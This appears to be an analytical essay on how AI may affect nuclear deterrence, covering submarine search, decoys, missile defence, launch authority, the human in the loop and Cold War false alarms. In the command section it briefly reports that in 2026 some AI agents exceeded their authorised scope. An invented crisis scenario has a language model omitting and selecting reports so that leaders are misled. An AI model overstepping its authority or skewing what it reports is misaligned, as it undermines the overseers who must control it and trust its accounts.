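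An attacker's strikes can also share a flaw. If the attacker believes it can destroy each of 100 launchers with probability 0.999, it expects about a 90% chance of destroying them all. If there is also a 10% chance that decoys have fooled its software and 40 launchers will survive, its chance of complete success falls only to about 81%. But if it fails, 40 launchers will probably survive instead of one or two. Peacetime tests may not reveal the problem, because a sensible defender saves its best decoys for a war.

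A separate question is how many weapons must survive to deter an attack. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a chapter from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes an optimistic school, close to Waltz, that thinks even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. On this view, a 12% chance of destroying all ten launchers would not tempt anyone to attack, because it leaves an 88% chance of nuclear retaliation. The optimists are probably right about a calm attacker in peacetime, but they are less convincing about a crisis, when each side may expect the other to strike first.

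### Geist and the case for deception

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks AI will help the hider more than the searcher. Herbert Lin of Stanford explains why in a review of Geist's 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2025). One reason is that sensor data can be wrong, and an enemy can make it wrong on purpose. The searcher therefore needs a theory of which data to ignore, but cannot derive one from the data alone, because any evidence for the theory might also be false.

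Geist's other reason comes from computer science. Many different arrangements of forces could explain the same sensor readings. More sensors rule some of these out, but they also add to the calculation. For the hardest problems, the computing time grows faster than anyone can add computers, so the answer would come too late for a commander to use.

Lin points out that this argument applies to the worst cases, so real searches may be easier, and that an approximate answer may be good enough and much quicker to compute. Finding nine in ten tanks would be a great success for a general, but an attacker who finds 90 of 100 nuclear launchers still faces the other ten. However, the attacker only needs to locate some large trucks and a few submarines, not understand the whole battlefield. The complexity argument shows that faster computers cannot guarantee success, but not how hard this particular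 search would be.

Geist's more practical argument is that the defender will react. It knows its own forces better than the attacker does, so it can simulate the search and test countermeasures. When radar exposed bombers, their crews flew low and dropped strips of metal to confuse it. Geist expects AI to be most useful for this kind of work. He imagines "fog-of-war machines". In *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review of the book, Karadeniz (2025) describes them as systems that combine deepfakes, false signals and radar deception.

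A country could react cheaply by building decoys. If it adds 300 convincing dummies to its 100 launchers, an attacker with 200 warheads can target only half of the 400 objects. If each warhead has a 90% chance of destroying its target, the attack destroys about 45 real launchers and leaves 55, even though the attacker has found all 100. The attacker could build more warheads or better software for telling launchers from dummies, but the defender would then improve the dummies.

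Geist's argument is weaker if the defender does not know its submarines are vulnerable. American submarines trailed Soviet ones secretly, and a navy that does not know anyone is following its submarines has no reason to change them. Countermeasures also take time. A submarine's noise depends partly on its hull and machinery, which are difficult to change once it is in service, and navies keep submarines for decades.

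The Modern War Institute article concludes, much as Geist does, that advanced AI will "accelerate and distort" deterrence without erasing it. Russia and Ukraine have both fielded large numbers of decoys that imitate how real equipment looks to cameras, radar and heat sensors. The article raises the possibility of underwater drones that mimic a missile submarine and false images inserted into a satellite feed. It predicts that any lead in the contest between deception and detection will be brief and hard to measure.

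The effect on stability could be good or bad. Governments that cannot tell how vulnerable they are may build more weapons and spy more aggressively. But an attacker who cannot trust its own picture of the enemy has a good reason not to attack. The article leaves open which effect would be stronger, and there is little evidence to settle it. The history of decoys and jamming makes "not erasing" a reasonable forecast for countries that can afford to keep up, but it is little help in predicting what will happen to those that cannot.

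### Could a wide lead in AI break the pattern?

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Govind Pimpale (2026), a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that one country could get so far ahead in AI that the usual countermeasures would fail. He focuses more on AI that does engineering than on AI-assisted search. He thinks that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military equipment by a factor of ten. A country with that advantage could build equipment that was always possible in principle but far too expensive.

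He says that a disarming attacker would have to prevent launch on warning, destroy the submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept whatever is left, and overcome its own leaders' horror of using nuclear weapons. He proposes finding the submarines with large numbers of radar satellites, which can sometimes detect the wake a submarine leaves on the surface, and satellites with lasers that can see about 200 metres down in clear weather. He admits that these would give only occasional sightings, so the attacker would also need underwater drones to follow the submarines. The radar satellites would also find trucks. Missiles fired from submarines on a low path could cover 2,000 km in ten minutes, which corresponds to the middle row of the table on driving distances.

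This answers some of Horowitz's doubts. Horowitz says that tracking submarines needs better batteries and smaller electronics as well as AI, and Pimpale replies, in effect, that AI will help design the batteries and electronics. They disagree mainly about how much engineering work AI can take over, and how soon.

Pimpale's central idea is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of a weapon with the cost of stopping it. For example, a side building $1 million missiles wins the competition against a side building $10 million interceptors, but loses if the interceptors cost $100,000.

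The price in that example falls a hundredfold, whereas Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. His evidence for large savings comes partly from the accounts of two space-launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. Research and development takes 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21% or 22%. If AI eliminated both, the rest would still be 31% to 51% of the total, so costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale expects parts to get cheaper too. A satellite's star tracker, for example, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. He could be right about that, but a tenfold saving would require factories and suppliers to change as much as design offices.

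The defender would also see the satellites going up. Pimpale considers three responses. The defender could build more launchers, but it would eventually be outbuilt if the attacker's costs were much lower. It could negotiate a treaty, though the attacker would have little reason to sign one while ahead. Or it could try to slow the attacker's AI programme, for example by sabotage, before the gap became too wide. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* mentions a related proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called "mutually-assured AI malfunction", in which rivals deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt.

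Pimpale says less about cheap deception. A defender that can confuse satellites with dummies does not have to match each satellite with a silo, and dummies are simple to make without advanced AI. His scenario is most plausible if the leading country's software can see through every dummy and the defender does not get similar software before the satellites and interceptors are finished. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer post by Pimpale, limits the claim in other ways. Only the United States and China could plausibly attempt such an attack, and it would be most feasible as a surprise in peacetime, when most weapons are at known locations. A country could make the attack much harder without any new technology by sending more of its submarines to sea and more of its trucks into the field.

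Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner of an AI race could dominate everyone else, as advocates of racing often assume, and they count nuclear instability among the risks of racing. Lawfare describes a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, whoever gets it first will not rule the world, but if it undermines deterrence, the countries about to lose theirs will take great risks to keep it.

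Those risks could begin before anyone has the capability. Pimpale expects governments that merely believe it exists to build more weapons, shorten their decision times and rely more on launch on warning. Shanahan argues that AI that reliably located mobile launchers or submarines would increase the incentive to strike first.

For the United States, Russia and China, AI seems more likely to weaken the assumption that some nuclear forces would survive an attack than to end it. All three have several kinds of launcher and can add decoys or hide more of their forces. A country with ten launchers near a much stronger enemy has fewer options, and AI could plausibly leave it unable to assume that any would survive. Even so, its enemy would have to trust software that it could never test in an actual attack.

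### Missile defence after a partly successful strike

An attacker that can shoot down surviving missiles does not have to destroy every launcher. American planners understood this early. A declassified study, *Counterforce and Damage Limiting Capability in Central War 1970*, found that Soviet submarines might still be able to do great damage after even a very effective attack on Soviet land-based missiles. It then examined missile defences and civil defence as complementary ways to limit that damage.

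An old American objection to missile defence is that a small defence works best against a weakened enemy. Suppose a country has 40 interceptors, each with an even chance of stopping a missile. If its enemy fires 100 missiles, the interceptors stop about 20 and 80 get through. If the country has struck first and only 19 missiles are left, it can fire two interceptors at each. Each missile then has a one-in-four chance of getting through, and about five do. The defence reduces the damage by a fifth in the first case and by three-quarters in the second, and this difference lowers the first-strike threshold described earlier.

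Even so, the chance of stopping all 19 missiles is only about 0.4%, and the example leaves out missiles with several warheads and the decoys they can carry. But if AI-assisted search reduced the survivors from 19 to one, the country could fire all 40 interceptors at that missile and would almost certainly stop it, unless the interceptors shared a flaw that it exploited. Better search and better defence make each other more valuable, so a rival that sees both being built has reason to worry even if neither would be enough alone.

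Among American programmes, Golden Dome raises this worry most directly. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which once limited such defences, ended in 2002. President Trump ordered the system in January 2025 and said that May that it would cost about $175 billion and be working before the end of his term. The United States was still pursuing it in June 2026, according to Pimpale. He compares it to Brilliant Pebbles, a 1980s plan to put interceptors in orbit that Washington abandoned because of the cost. He thinks a system that could reliably stop the missiles that survive a first strike would need tens of thousands of such interceptors.

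A space-based missile defense needs so many interceptors because satellites in low orbit keep moving, and at any moment most of them are too far from the launch site to stop a missile. An enemy that fires all its missiles at once from one region can overwhelm the interceptors overhead, but one that has lost most of its missiles to a first strike may not have enough left to do so. Chinese planners already worry about this with the American interceptors in Alaska.

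According to the Arms Control Association, China accuses the United States in a white paper of deliberately "blurring the line between missile defense and strategic offense". China also says it is improving its early warning, its ability to penetrate defences, its speed of response and the survivability of its forces. Some of these measures are safer than others, because missiles that are harder to find reduce the need to launch on warning, while a faster response makes launching on warning easier.

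Fetter and Glaser (2005) concluded in *Counterforce Revisited* that planning to limit damage from a small nuclear force might be worth its dangers under a narrow set of conditions, but that Washington should not rely on it to support a more assertive foreign policy. Better search software might widen those conditions a little against North Korea. Against Russia or China, it would more likely lead to decoys, extra missiles and shorter decision times. The Modern War Institute article also raises the possibility that countries worried about Golden Dome will come to see automated retaliation as necessary.

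## Control over launch: delegation, automation and the human in the loop

Launchers that survive an attack can deter it only if somebody can still order them to fire. But a command system that makes retaliation easier after an attack can also make an accidental or unauthorised launch easier before one. Specialists call this the always/never dilemma, because nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and never otherwise. Feaver (2017) told the US Senate in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* that measures to meet one requirement tend to undermine the other, and that no single solution is best for all times.

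Suppose each officer able to launch has a 10% chance of being dead or out of contact when a genuine order comes, and a 1% chance of launching without one during a crisis. If the officers fail independently, these invented figures give the following results.

| Who has to act | A genuine order goes unanswered | A launch happens without an order |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 10% | 1% |
| Either of two officers | 1% | 2% |
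| Both of two officers | 19% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three officers | 2.8% | 0.03% |

Requiring a second officer to agree makes an unauthorized launch less likely, but makes it more likely that a valid order won't be carried out. Adding a third officer, and requiring any two to act, makes both dangers smaller than they were with one. Governments can therefore ease the dilemma by paying for more people and equipment, but only if these are independent. The loss of one radio station could cut off all three officers, and one forged order could fool them all.

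### Eisenhower's advance permission

In predelegation, a leader authorizes subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. This helps ensure that the weapons can always be used when needed, because an enemy can no longer prevent retaliation by killing the president. *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*, a 1956 American policy paper available on the President and the Bomb website, let the president decide what authority to give in advance.

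President Eisenhower first delegated authority to use nuclear weapons in the mid-1950s, for air defence. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) describes plans to use thousands of nuclear air-defence weapons against Soviet bombers. Commanders would have had little time to consult the White House about each raid. Other documents the Archive obtained show that presidents accepted "almost automatic" nuclear use against incoming bombers but tried to prevent impulsive use elsewhere.

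In May 1957 Eisenhower approved a broader authorisation, and officials spent about three years turning it into instructions for senior commanders. Burr (2001) published the partly censored text in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. A commander who could not reach the president in time could use nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack on the United States or a major assault on large American forces abroad. His authority ended as soon as he could reach the president or a successor. The assault on American forces did not have to be nuclear, so if Warsaw Pact tanks had suddenly overrun American troops in West Germany and the American commander in Europe could not reach the president in time, he could have used nuclear weapons first.

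Eisenhower worked on the wording to ensure that nobody assumed this authority "through accident or misinformation". At a meeting in June 1958 he objected that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. The State Department's Office of the Historian has published the Atlantic commander's version as *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*. Even after a confirmed nuclear attack on the United States, the commander had to warn the crews of his retaliatory forces that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

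Practice seems to have been looser than the written instructions. Pacific Command's headquarters in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of every day, and during those periods its commander, Admiral Harry Felt, held the authority to use nuclear weapons. He reportedly delegated it to the next level of command, whose ships and bases often lost contact with Hawaii. Delegation that wide would be hard to reconcile with Eisenhower's insistence that only six or seven people read the instructions.

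The instructions apparently remained in force under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. In 1998 unnamed sources told the newspaper that some elements still existed, and the White House would not comment. Political scientist Giles David Arceneaux argues more generally that states endanger stability when they delegate authority to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis. In Ellsberg's terms, an opponent will think an attack more likely if a dozen commanders can order one instead of only the president.

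### Locks and sole authority

Coded locks, officially called permissive action links, help ensure that nuclear weapons are never used without authorization. Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in June 1962, four months before the Cuban Missile Crisis strengthened the case for them. The computer scientist Bellovin (2004) says they were originally meant to stop America's allies from using the weapons, though terrorists and rogue American troops were also concerns. American warheads also contain sensors that prevent detonation unless they detect the spin, acceleration and altitude changes of a real flight.

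A coded lock is secure only if its code is handled properly. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear safety, wrote that the Air Force set all the codes for its silo missiles to eight zeros because it feared it would not have them when it needed them. Bellovin objects in *The secret code is 00000000* that Blair confused the coded locks with other "use control systems". If a code was set to zeros on either kind of device, it is a good example of what Feaver calls the paradox of control. The more tightly senior leaders restrict their subordinates, the more reason the subordinates have to find a way around the restriction, and the leaders may never learn of it.

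The president's exclusive power to order the use of American nuclear weapons is known as sole authority. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* presents it as the American solution to the problem of keeping the most destructive weapons under civilian control. The Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Cyber Conflict* treats civilian control as a third demand alongside "always" and "never", since measures that strengthen it can make the other two harder to meet. Sole authority keeps the decision away from generals, but it makes the system depend on one person being alive, reachable and able to judge the situation correctly. Some reformers want other cabinet members to certify a launch order in certain circumstances. That would move the United States from the first row of the table towards the third, lowering the risk of a wrongful launch but raising the risk that an emergency goes unanswered.

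The least controversial automation in this system comes after the president's decision. As Horowitz notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a person had to activate the American system for sending launch orders, but it then delivered them to scattered commanders automatically. This kind of automation makes it more likely that weapons will be launched when ordered, while leaving the decision to the president. Feaver points out that engineers could have removed people from the launch sequence altogether decades ago, and that every generation of American leaders has thought this extremely foolish.

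### AI in nuclear command in 2026

Officials have said more about how they intend to use AI in nuclear command than about what they have installed. In March 2025 General Cotton of US Strategic Command told the Senate that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions, and that there were opportunities to adopt it "into the nuclear systems architecture". Six months later Shanahan judged that no nuclear state seemed to intend direct integration of AI. This is compatible with Cotton's testimony only if "direct" refers to warning and launch, not work such as maintenance, planning and network security. Hays wrote in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit decision to use AI at the points where officials make critical nuclear decisions.

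The AI programmes American officials have disclosed are mostly peripheral to nuclear command. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI that picks out missile trajectories in cluttered data. The Pentagon is linking sensors and weapons across the armed services with AI-assisted networks, which it designed for conventional war but could adapt for nuclear use. Scharre and Depp (2026), two analysts of military AI, report progress on using AI to protect nuclear command networks from cyberattack. They judge that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The Pentagon has already used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its operations in Iran.

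The Iran example supports Shanahan's concern about indirect influence. In a nuclear crisis, the president would probably receive assessments from some of the same intelligence staffs, using some of the same software. This is an inference, but it requires fewer assumptions than the idea that the Pentagon is secretly automating launch decisions.

Less is public about China. Mennesson and Harjani (2025) write in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* that Washington and Beijing have both been exploring AI for nuclear command, but that neither government's latest AI policy mentions this use. China's July 2025 plan for global AI governance leaves out military uses. Chinese experts discuss how AI could improve situational awareness, missile guidance and targeting, which shows interest but not deployment. Mennesson and Harjani leave open whether the silence reflects inattention or a wish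 to keep rivals uncertain.

| State | Official statements | Evidence of programmes | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI will speed up human decisions; people stay in control | Network security; experiments in missile tracking | Intelligence software will shape nuclear advice indirectly |
| China | Agreed with the United States in 2024 that humans should control nuclear use | Expert discussion, but no named programme | Possible uses in situational awareness and targeting |
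| Russia | Putin called in 2022 for AI at every level of military decision-making | Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear weapon | More willing than others to send out nuclear weapons without crews |
| Britain and France | Promised human control in a joint paper with the United States in 2022 | None that Shanahan or Horowitz describes | Little reason to take risks if their submarines are safe |
| North Korea and Pakistan | North Korea's law promises automatic retaliation but does not mention computers | None that Shanahan or Horowitz describes | Vulnerable forces may make automation tempting |

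Neither author describes a programme in India or Israel. That is weak evidence that none exists, because all nine nuclear-armed governments keep their command systems secret, and software is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

### Weapons without crews

A state can also remove people from the weapon itself. In 2018 President Putin announced an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a very large nuclear warhead. Russia calls it Poseidon (earlier name Status-6). Horowitz describes it as closer to a torpedo than to a submarine. In theory Russia could keep it near an enemy's coast for years. In 2026 he reported controversy over whether the system exists and, if so, how close Russia is to deploying it.

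How much Poseidon would weaken human control depends on how Russia would use it. If a leader ordered an attack and a submarine then released Poseidon, the weapon would differ little from a ballistic missile, which also has no crew and cannot be called back, except that it would take much longer to arrive. The control problem would be far greater if Poseidon waited off the American coast. Underwater it would often be out of contact with Moscow, and its designers would have to decide in advance what it does when it receives no signal.

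If an uncrewed weapon is programmed to do nothing when it loses contact, an enemy can disarm it by destroying the transmitters. Feaver says such systems "fail impotent". If the weapon is programmed to attack instead, a broken antenna could start a nuclear war. An uncrewed weapon has only the checks its designers thought of, whereas a submarine crew that lost contact could put up a mast, listen to civilian radio and argue about what to do, and Eisenhower's commanders had to keep trying to reach the president.

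Russian sources have also speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers. The United States rejected that option for its new B-21. In 2016 General Robin Rand, whose command was to fly the aircraft, said he liked "the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions. Horowitz sees a case for uncrewed launchers, because a country with few launchers might feel safer if some could stay at sea or in the air for months, and so have less reason to fire early. This is plausible for a vehicle that fires only when ordered, but such a vehicle needs a reliable radio link, which a small nuclear power under attack is likely to lose.

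### What the person in the loop can see

The usual promise about AI and nuclear weapons is to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must take part in the decision. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review applied this to all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. The requirement is easy to check for execution, such as whether two officers have to turn keys, but "informing" could cover every sensor, database and summary behind the president's briefing. The promise also doesn't specify what the person must see, how much time they must have, or how free they must be to refuse.

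In a hypothetical crisis, a country's satellites detect 600 hot spots in one night in a region with forest fires and missile bases. Four kinds of software handle the information before it reaches the president.

| Stage | What the software does | What the person sees | What the person does not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Discards 588 hot spots as fires or factories | A duty officer confirms that the other 12 are real heat sources | Several discarded fires looked almost the same as the 12 |
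| Intelligence | A language model condenses 3,000 reports to one page | An analyst reads that missile units are leaving their bases | Three reports mentioned a planned exercise, and the model left them out as old |
| Assessment | Combines both and puts the chance of an attack within hours at 70% | A general sees two sources that agree | The language model had the list of 12 hot spots and chose its reports to match |
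| Options | Ranks 40 responses by how many silo missiles each would save | The president sees the top three | "Wait for more evidence" came ninth, because the score ignored the chance of a false alarm |

The president rejects the first option and chooses the second. No machine has launched anything, and four people have each approved a step. But nobody has seen the planned exercise or considered waiting, and the two sources that reassured the general were not independent. The American practice of requiring two kinds of sensor guards against this error, but software that mixes the sources can undo that protection without anyone noticing.

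Adding reviewers helps less when they all rely on the same information. If three officials have separate evidence and each independently catches 90% of errors, one error in a thousand gets past all three. But if they all read the same summary, and it leaves out what they need to spot an error, the second and third will probably miss it for the same reason as the first.

Presidents have always depended on others to select the information and options they see. Radar computers have discarded signals since the early 1960s, and a military planning staff has drawn up the attack options since 1960. Those selections had serious faults too, but a president can ask a general why waiting is not on the list, and the general can usually find the officer who removed it. Hays wants similar answers from software and concedes that they become harder to get as AI becomes more capable.

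Several changes would make the human role in the example more than a formality. Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options. Hays recommends independent audits and tests in which a team tries to fool the system. A second team of analysts could work from the raw data without seeing the software's conclusions. Planners could also require that the president's options always include waiting.

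Most of these measures take time, which is scarce in a missile attack. AI could help by sorting data faster, leaving people more time. Feaver thinks the best reforms give the president and his advisers longer to deliberate, provided the weapons remain usable. Hays also sees an opportunity to bring more people into the discussion. But commanders could just as easily use the saved time to launch sooner. Hays's highest category of risk includes both a launch that no human has authorised and AI advice that leaders treat as authoritative under time pressure. He rates as medium the risk that software reroutes communications and accidentally leaves key people out. In the example, one of those people might have known about the exercise.

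### Does a secure force make a government careful?

Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after a first strike, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. A government that expects to lose its weapons or leaders within minutes has a reason to accept unreliable software, while one with submarines safely at sea can wait for better evidence. He contrasts senior American officials' lack of enthusiasm with Russia's interest in uncrewed weapons, but calls his claim an empirical question that evidence from the coming years will help to settle.

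Russia is a difficult case for Horowitz, who calls it "a large caveat" to his expectation that states will want to keep control of their weapons. It has more usable warheads than any other country, some of them on submarines and mobile launchers, so by a simple count it should be among the nuclear powers least worried about their ability to retaliate. Horowitz explains its interest in Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, by its conventional weakness compared with the United States, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is reasonable, but conventional weakness is a different cause from doubt about retaliation. Another explanation is that Moscow fears American missile defences. This would support the claim that doubt about retaliation leads states to automate, as long as there is evidence of the fear other than Poseidon itself. Otherwise the argument is circular,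 because it uses Poseidon both as proof of Russia's insecurity and as the behaviour that the insecurity is meant to explain.

In the late 1950s the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, but Eisenhower still delegated launch authority, partly because he might be out of reach when an attack came. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads when it built Perimeter, its semi-automated system for passing on launch authority. In both cases leaders worried about their ability to give the order as well as about the weapons. Confidence in retaliation therefore depends on whether both the weapons and the command system would survive, and confidence in the command system seems to be the better guide to which states automate launch. This is a small change to Horowitz's argument, since he also mentions states that fear losing their leaders.

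Regime type offers a rival explanation, which Horowitz discusses himself. An autocrat who distrusts his officers may want fewer people between himself and the weapons, in case they refuse an order or turn against him. Russia and North Korea are both autocracies facing stronger opponents, so their choices cannot tell us which cause matters more. To test the claim, researchers would have to judge each government's confidence before it adopts the software, for example from how many submarines it keeps at sea and how it protects its leaders. The following findings would then count against Horowitz:

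- A government that fears for its forces and its leaders has suitable AI but keeps it out of warning and launch.
- A government with a secure force puts opaque software into its warning system anyway, perhaps to save staff or match a rival.
- China relies more on AI in launch decisions as its weapons and command posts become harder to destroy.
- Autocracies automate and democracies do not, however secure their forces are.

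Even if the claim is right, it covers only the risks that a government knows it is taking. The United States has one of the most secure forces in the world, yet it is quickly adopting AI for intelligence work because that work does not look like a nuclear risk. In the invented crisis, a country could have every submarine safely at sea and still receive the misleading summary.

### Written rules and learned behaviour

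Earlier automation followed written instructions. Perimeter's designers could list the conditions that would activate it, and Eisenhower could read a draft and strike out a vague phrase. Learned software has no such text, and its behaviour in a new situation depends on patterns that nobody chose. This is the strongest reason to think that AI breaks with the past, because the "never" requirement must hold in every situation, including those that nobody has imagined.

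Testing a learned system cannot make up for the lack of written rules that engineers can read. Suppose developers run the system through 1,000 simulated crises, and it never wrongly recommends a launch. A system with an error rate of 0.3% would still pass that test about 5% of the time, since 0.997 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.05. So the developers can rule out only error rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. To rule out rates above one in a million, they would need about three million simulated crises without an error, and the simulations would have to resemble real crises that have never happened. Engineers also need to test rules written by hand, but they can check those rules by reading them too.

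Shanahan is also concerned that learned systems that each work well alone may produce surprising results when they exchange information. Shanahan's other concern is that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own across networks, are even harder to constrain, because it is much easier to tell an agent what to do than to enforce everything it must not do. In 2026 AI developers reported incidents outside nuclear command in which some of their agents had exceeded their authorised scope.

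Nuclear command has always relied on people, whose behaviour nobody could fully specify. Eisenhower's carefully worded instructions did not stop authority to use nuclear weapons from spreading among commanders in the Pacific. Hand-written software can also surprise its programmers, as the Soviet false alarm of 1983 showed. Governments dealt with unpredictable people by requiring two of them to act together, splitting secret codes between them and putting locks on the weapons. Part of this approach also works for software, because a learned program without access to the codes cannot fire a weapon, however strangely it behaves.

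Unlike officers with different training, who may make different mistakes, two copies of one program will make the same mistake. Most officers also dread nuclear war and look for reasons to doubt an alarm, while a program has that caution only if its developers manage to build it in. Giving learned software the authority to fire would therefore be a real break from predelegation, and from Perimeter too if officers made its final decision. Identifiable people would no longer decide whether to fire or be able to hold back. Governments can still avoid this by denying such software access to the launch codes.

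A coded lock can stop a false launch order from being carried out because only a genuine order carries the code. There is no equally simple protection for the advice that reaches the president. A warning of attack carries no such code, so someone still has to judge whether it is true.

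## Early warning, false alarms and trust in machines

Warning officers in the United States and the Soviet Union had to make that judgement several times during the Cold War, when their equipment falsely indicated an attack. None of the equipment used machine learning. The four best-known false alarms, in 1960, 1979, 1980 and 1983, had different causes, and people had different reasons to doubt each one.

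### Four false alarms

On 5 October 1960 a new American radar at Thule, in Greenland, mistook the moon for missiles coming over the North Pole. It sent a warning to NORAD, the American-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, with a stated certainty of 99.9%, according to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015). A radar measures distance by how long an echo takes to return. An echo from a missile 4,000 km away takes under three hundredths of a second, while one from the moon takes about two and a half seconds. By then the radar had sent out many more pulses, and its computer matched the late echo with a recent pulse, so the moon looked like something much closer.

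Accounts differ on why NORAD doubted the alarm. Time magazine, describing a television re-creation of the night, reported that the computers showed no launch point or predicted landing point for the objects. The popular history site Today I Found Out says that a senior NORAD officer asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was. Khrushchev was in New York for a United Nations meeting, and the officer thought Moscow was unlikely to attack the United States while he was there. Both accounts could be true, though the second comes from a weaker source.

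The alarm of 9 November 1979 was much more convincing. During a routine computer test, simulated attack data got into NORAD's live warning system. According to Wright's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015), the screens showed a full-scale Soviet strike of the kind that would destroy American command centres, bombers and silo missiles. Other command posts saw the same false data, which seemed to rule out a local fault. *False Alarm*, a declassified memo to President Carter, states that NORAD's computers automatically passed such warnings to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Officers exposed the error by checking with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no launches. By then, according to the Arms Control Association, American bombers and missiles had gone on full alert and the emergency command aircraft had taken off.

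In the early morning of 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip put false numbers of attacking missiles into NORAD's messages. A telephone call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, with a report of 2,200 Soviet missiles. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates this call to November 1979, but June 1980 is more plausible because a White House memo written that week, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), puts the June alarm in the early morning. Officers doubted the alarm because the numbers on their screens kept changing without any pattern and the sensors again showed nothing. Three days later the computers produced almost the same data. Some bomber crews started their engines, according to the memo, but this time the command aircraft stayed where it was.

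On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty in a bunker near Moscow, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He had reason to believe the alarm, because the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier and relations with Washington were very tense (*Nuclear false alarm*, Physics Today, 2016). But he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new satellites, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for rocket exhaust.

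Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. A more detailed account of Soviet procedure from Pavel Podvig's Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) makes this less likely. A warning could trigger only a preliminary command, which prepared the forces to retaliate later. The Soviet Union's geography left it too little time to launch on warning, even if it had wanted to. If Podvig is right, several other people would also have had to make mistakes before anyone fired. Petrov's judgement still mattered, because a report of an attack would have reached leaders who already feared one.

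An alert officer could see that the alarms of 1960 and 1983 did not look much like a real attack. In 1979 the data looked exactly like a real attack, and only a check that bypassed NORAD's computers could show that the alarm was false.

### Launch on warning and the minutes it leaves

False alarms are most dangerous to a country that is prepared to launch on warning. Launching before the warheads land could save its silo missiles, but it leaves leaders very little time to decide. The Greenland radar and its two sister stations were supposed to alert commanders at least 15 minutes before impact, according to the Air Defense Command's official *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*. Satellites detect a launch much earlier, but waiting for radar to confirm it takes half of a 30-minute flight.

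Suppose satellites detect an attack after one minute and radar confirms it 15 minutes before impact. Officers need three minutes to assess each report and two to brief the president. Missile crews need five minutes to receive and carry out an order, and their missiles must be clear of the silos two minutes before the enemy's warheads arrive.

| Attack | What the president waits for | Briefing ends | Last moment to decide | Time left to decide |
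|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-minute flight | Satellites only | Minute 6 | Minute 23 | 17 minutes |
| 30-minute flight | Satellites and radar | Minute 20 | Minute 23 | 3 minutes |
| 12-minute flight from a submarine | Satellites only | Minute 6 | Minute 5 | None |

These times are only illustrative, but they show that waiting for a second sensor to confirm an attack uses up most of the time a president has to think. Without that confirmation, he may be responding to a false alarm, such as one caused by sunlight on clouds.

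AI could ease this choice a little. Horowitz argues that software that recognises a launch faster could give leaders more time to think carefully. In the example, cutting each assessment from three minutes to thirty seconds would give the president five and a half minutes instead of three in the second row, and a minute and a half in the third. But the software could not make the missiles come over the radar's horizon any sooner, so most of the wait would remain.

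Some American officials doubted that launch on warning was worth having. In the autumn of 1979 Lieutenant Colonel William Odom, a member of Carter's national security staff, objected to a launch-on-warning option that planners had recently added to the war plan. In a memo published by the National Security Archive (2019), he wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that American missiles were under attack. He added that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. Keeping Moscow uncertain required the ability to launch quickly, but the president did not have to intend to use it.

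### How far to believe an alarm

The chance that an alarm is real depends on how accurate the warning system is and on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Suppose the chance of an attack in any given hour is one in a million. Suppose also that the system detects 99% of attacks and has a one-in-10,000 chance of raising a false alarm in an hour without one, or about one false alarm a year. A million hours would then include, on average, about 100 false alarms and one attack, which the system would almost certainly detect. So only about 1% of alarms would be real.

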